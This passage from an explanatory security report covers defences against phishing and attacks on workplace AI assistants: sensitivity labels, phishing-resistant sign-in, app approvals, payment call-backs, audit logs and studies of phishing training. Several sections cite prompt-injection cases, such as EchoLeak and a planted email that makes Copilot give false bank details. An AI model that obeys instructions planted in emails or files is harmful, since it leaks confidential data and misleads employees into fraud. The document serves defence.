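Even when the policy works, Microsoft's documentation lists several things it doesn't cover:

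- emails sent before January 1, 2025;
- calendar invitations;
- files stored anywhere other than SharePoint Online and OneDrive;
- the contents of files that a user uploads to the chat.

A blocked file can also still appear among an answer's citations, and a title such as "Restructuring plan, February" gives a good deal away.

Missing and inaccurate labels are the larger gap. Cyera found that 97% of sensitive data had no label, and that 83% of existing labels were wrong or too weak. If the 83% figure also holds for sensitive files, only about 0.5% of them have the right label. About 40% of the file types that companies use, including images and ZIP archives, can't carry a label.

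### Keeping outsiders' text out of answers

Sensitivity labels mark a company's confidential information. An attack like EchoLeak begins with a stranger's email, which would normally have no label, so the policy that hides Project Bunny would let Copilot read the fraudster's travel newsletter. Microsoft's documentation lists conditions based on labels and on sensitive data that a user types, such as card numbers, but none based on who sent an email.

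Some products offer ways to exclude outside material. Slack lets administrators restrict the files its AI uses, and Reddy and Gujral mention reports of new Copilot options for outside messages. Such a setting stops an attack at the retrieval stage, before the attacker's instructions reach the model. But Dana, in sales, could no longer get a summary of a customer's emails. The setting makes more sense for someone who can open many sensitive files and rarely deals with outsiders.

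Restricting only outside content would do little against lateral phishing, because an email from a colleague's hijacked account is internal. A supplier's PDF may also be treated as internal once an employee uploads it.

### Sign-in that works only on the genuine site

Between April 14 and 16, 2026, attackers emailed more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations about a supposed breach of the code of conduct. The emails came from outside the organisations but had sender names such as "Workforce Communications" and a notice at the top claiming that they were issued through an authorised internal channel. The links led through several pages to an adversary-in-the-middle server, the kind that Barracuda's testers used on the chief executive. Microsoft, which described the campaign, warns that such a server gets past any second sign-in step that is not *phishing-resistant*.

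A code from a phone is not phishing-resistant because the victim can type it into the wrong site. Security keys that follow the FIDO standard, and the passkeys built into many phones and laptops, have no code to type. They work like this:

1. When Dana registers a key with Microsoft, the device creates two linked numbers for Microsoft's web address. It keeps one secret and gives Microsoft the other.
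2. At each sign-in, Microsoft sends a fresh random number. The browser tells the device which site Dana is really on.
3. If the device has a secret for that site, it uses it to sign the random number.
4. Microsoft checks the signature with the number it received at registration.

On the attackers' site, the browser reports the attackers' address, for which the device has no secret, so the sign-in fails even if Dana believes the page is genuine. This defence would have stopped Barracuda's testers from taking over the chief executive's account if the account didn't also accept a password and a code. Attackers can steer people towards that weaker method if a company leaves it switched on.

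Microsoft recommends passwordless sign-in methods such as FIDO keys, and authenticator apps for accounts that still use passwords. Adding a code from an app is much better than using a password alone, but an attacker's server placed between the user and the real sign-in page can relay the code.

Phishing-resistant sign-in protects only the moment of signing in. Varonis has shown that a malicious browser extension can copy the session data afterwards and use it to enter the account. Phishing-resistant sign-in also doesn't stop CoPhish, in which the victim signs in on Microsoft's real page and then approves a harmful app. Nor does it protect against a false bank account number in an assistant's answer, since the employee is already signed in.

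### Old apps, guests and forgotten accounts

To prevent consent phishing, a company can require an administrator to approve each new app. An employee who falls for CoPhish would then send the administrator an approval request instead of giving the attacker access. Administrators can still be phished, and the requirement doesn't remove apps that employees approved earlier.

Varonis counted about 800 unverified apps with access to accounts in the average organisation and rated a quarter of them high-risk. An app that nobody has opened for months can still have permission to read sensitive data, so someone has to review old approvals as well as new requests.

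Unused accounts accumulate in the same way. Varonis found enabled accounts of former employees and contractors in 88% of organisations. Organisations averaged about 15,000 of these accounts and 176,000 inactive outside identities, though very large organisations presumably raise both averages considerably. A forgotten account is useful for lateral phishing because its owner has left and won't notice strange replies.

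The attacker in PromptArmor's Slack demonstration had to post in the workspace. Closing old accounts and setting guest accounts to expire reduces the number of people who can do that. A current contractor can still post, and an attacker doesn't need a workspace account to email an employee.

### Confirming a payment by another route

In Barracuda's test, the finance team's confirmation went to a mailbox the testers controlled. A message in Teams might have been no safer, since one Microsoft sign-in usually gives access to both email and Teams.

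An employee can check a suspicious request independently by phone if the number comes from records that predate the request. A number from the suspicious email or from an AI assistant's answer is no use for this. Bargury showed that a planted email could control the bank details Copilot gave, and a phone number would be no harder to fake.

Such calls cost little compared with the losses. If each call takes $10 of staff time, the calls pay for themselves if they prevent one fraud the size of Barracuda's, $247,500, in every 24,750 changes of bank details. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, or an intruder will write as the chief executive and ask for an exception. The rule protects only payments, so a company needs something else to protect passwords and files.

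### Records of what an assistant read

After a break-in, investigators need records of the questions the assistant was asked, the emails and files it retrieved, and any actions it took. The citations in its answers aren't enough, because the attackers' messages were missing from them in EchoLeak and in one of the Slack demonstrations. A company would have needed the same records to find out which confidential emails Copilot had summarised in January 2026.

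Microsoft's audit logs have not always been reliable. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* mentions criticism of Copilot in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs. Datadog Security Labs also found changes to Copilot Studio agents missing from Microsoft's logs.

Good logs create a privacy problem, because employees ask assistants about illnesses, grievances and pay. Microsoft sensibly has an administrator role that can edit Copilot's data policies but can't read people's prompts and answers. Logs also can't prevent a quick theft unless software checks them as they arrive, for instance for a request to hide sign-in alerts.

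### The training trial at UC San Diego Health

Many employers rely on training, usually an annual course plus simulated phishing emails that take anyone who clicks the link to a page of advice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested both methods on 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation.

The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got either general advice or advice about that email, as either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

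On average, 1.7 percentage points fewer people clicked in the trained groups than in the control group. For every 1,000 employees who get a phishing email, that is 17 fewer clicks. The subject of the email mattered far more, as six of the ten emails show:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
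| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked on a phishing email at least once. The two most successful emails covered topics that employees expect to hear about from their employer, and training made little difference to the more successful one. This is discouraging for training as a defence against insider phishing.

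The annual course did no better, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. But because every employee had to take the course, the trial can't show how people with no training would behave.

The effect was small partly because few employees read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished the pages of plain advice showed no such improvement, which is some evidence against that explanation.

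Defenders of training can point to this result and to *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of simulated emails and immediate feedback. Ho, Mirian and colleagues caution that click rates can fall over time just because later emails are less convincing, which is why they used a control group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* used randomised groups and adjusted for the month, but acknowledges that this did not remove all such distortions. It also found that when new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce, they accounted for about 25% of successful phishing. That made them at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for it, which is a good reason to train them first.

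Ariana Mirian, one of the researchers, said the results suggest that training programmes "in their current form" are not effective, according to UC San Diego. UC San Diego Health has responded by expanding in-person sessions for particular departments while keeping the annual course and monthly simulations, according to HealthTech (2025). Microsoft, which sells phishing simulations, still recommends them.

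The evidence is better for teaching employees to report suspicious messages. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that giving employees advice after they clicked didn't help and could make them more susceptible. But employees' reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, and people kept reporting throughout the study. Reports may matter even more with AI assistants, because if Dana's summary contains a false security alert, no colleague sees it there.
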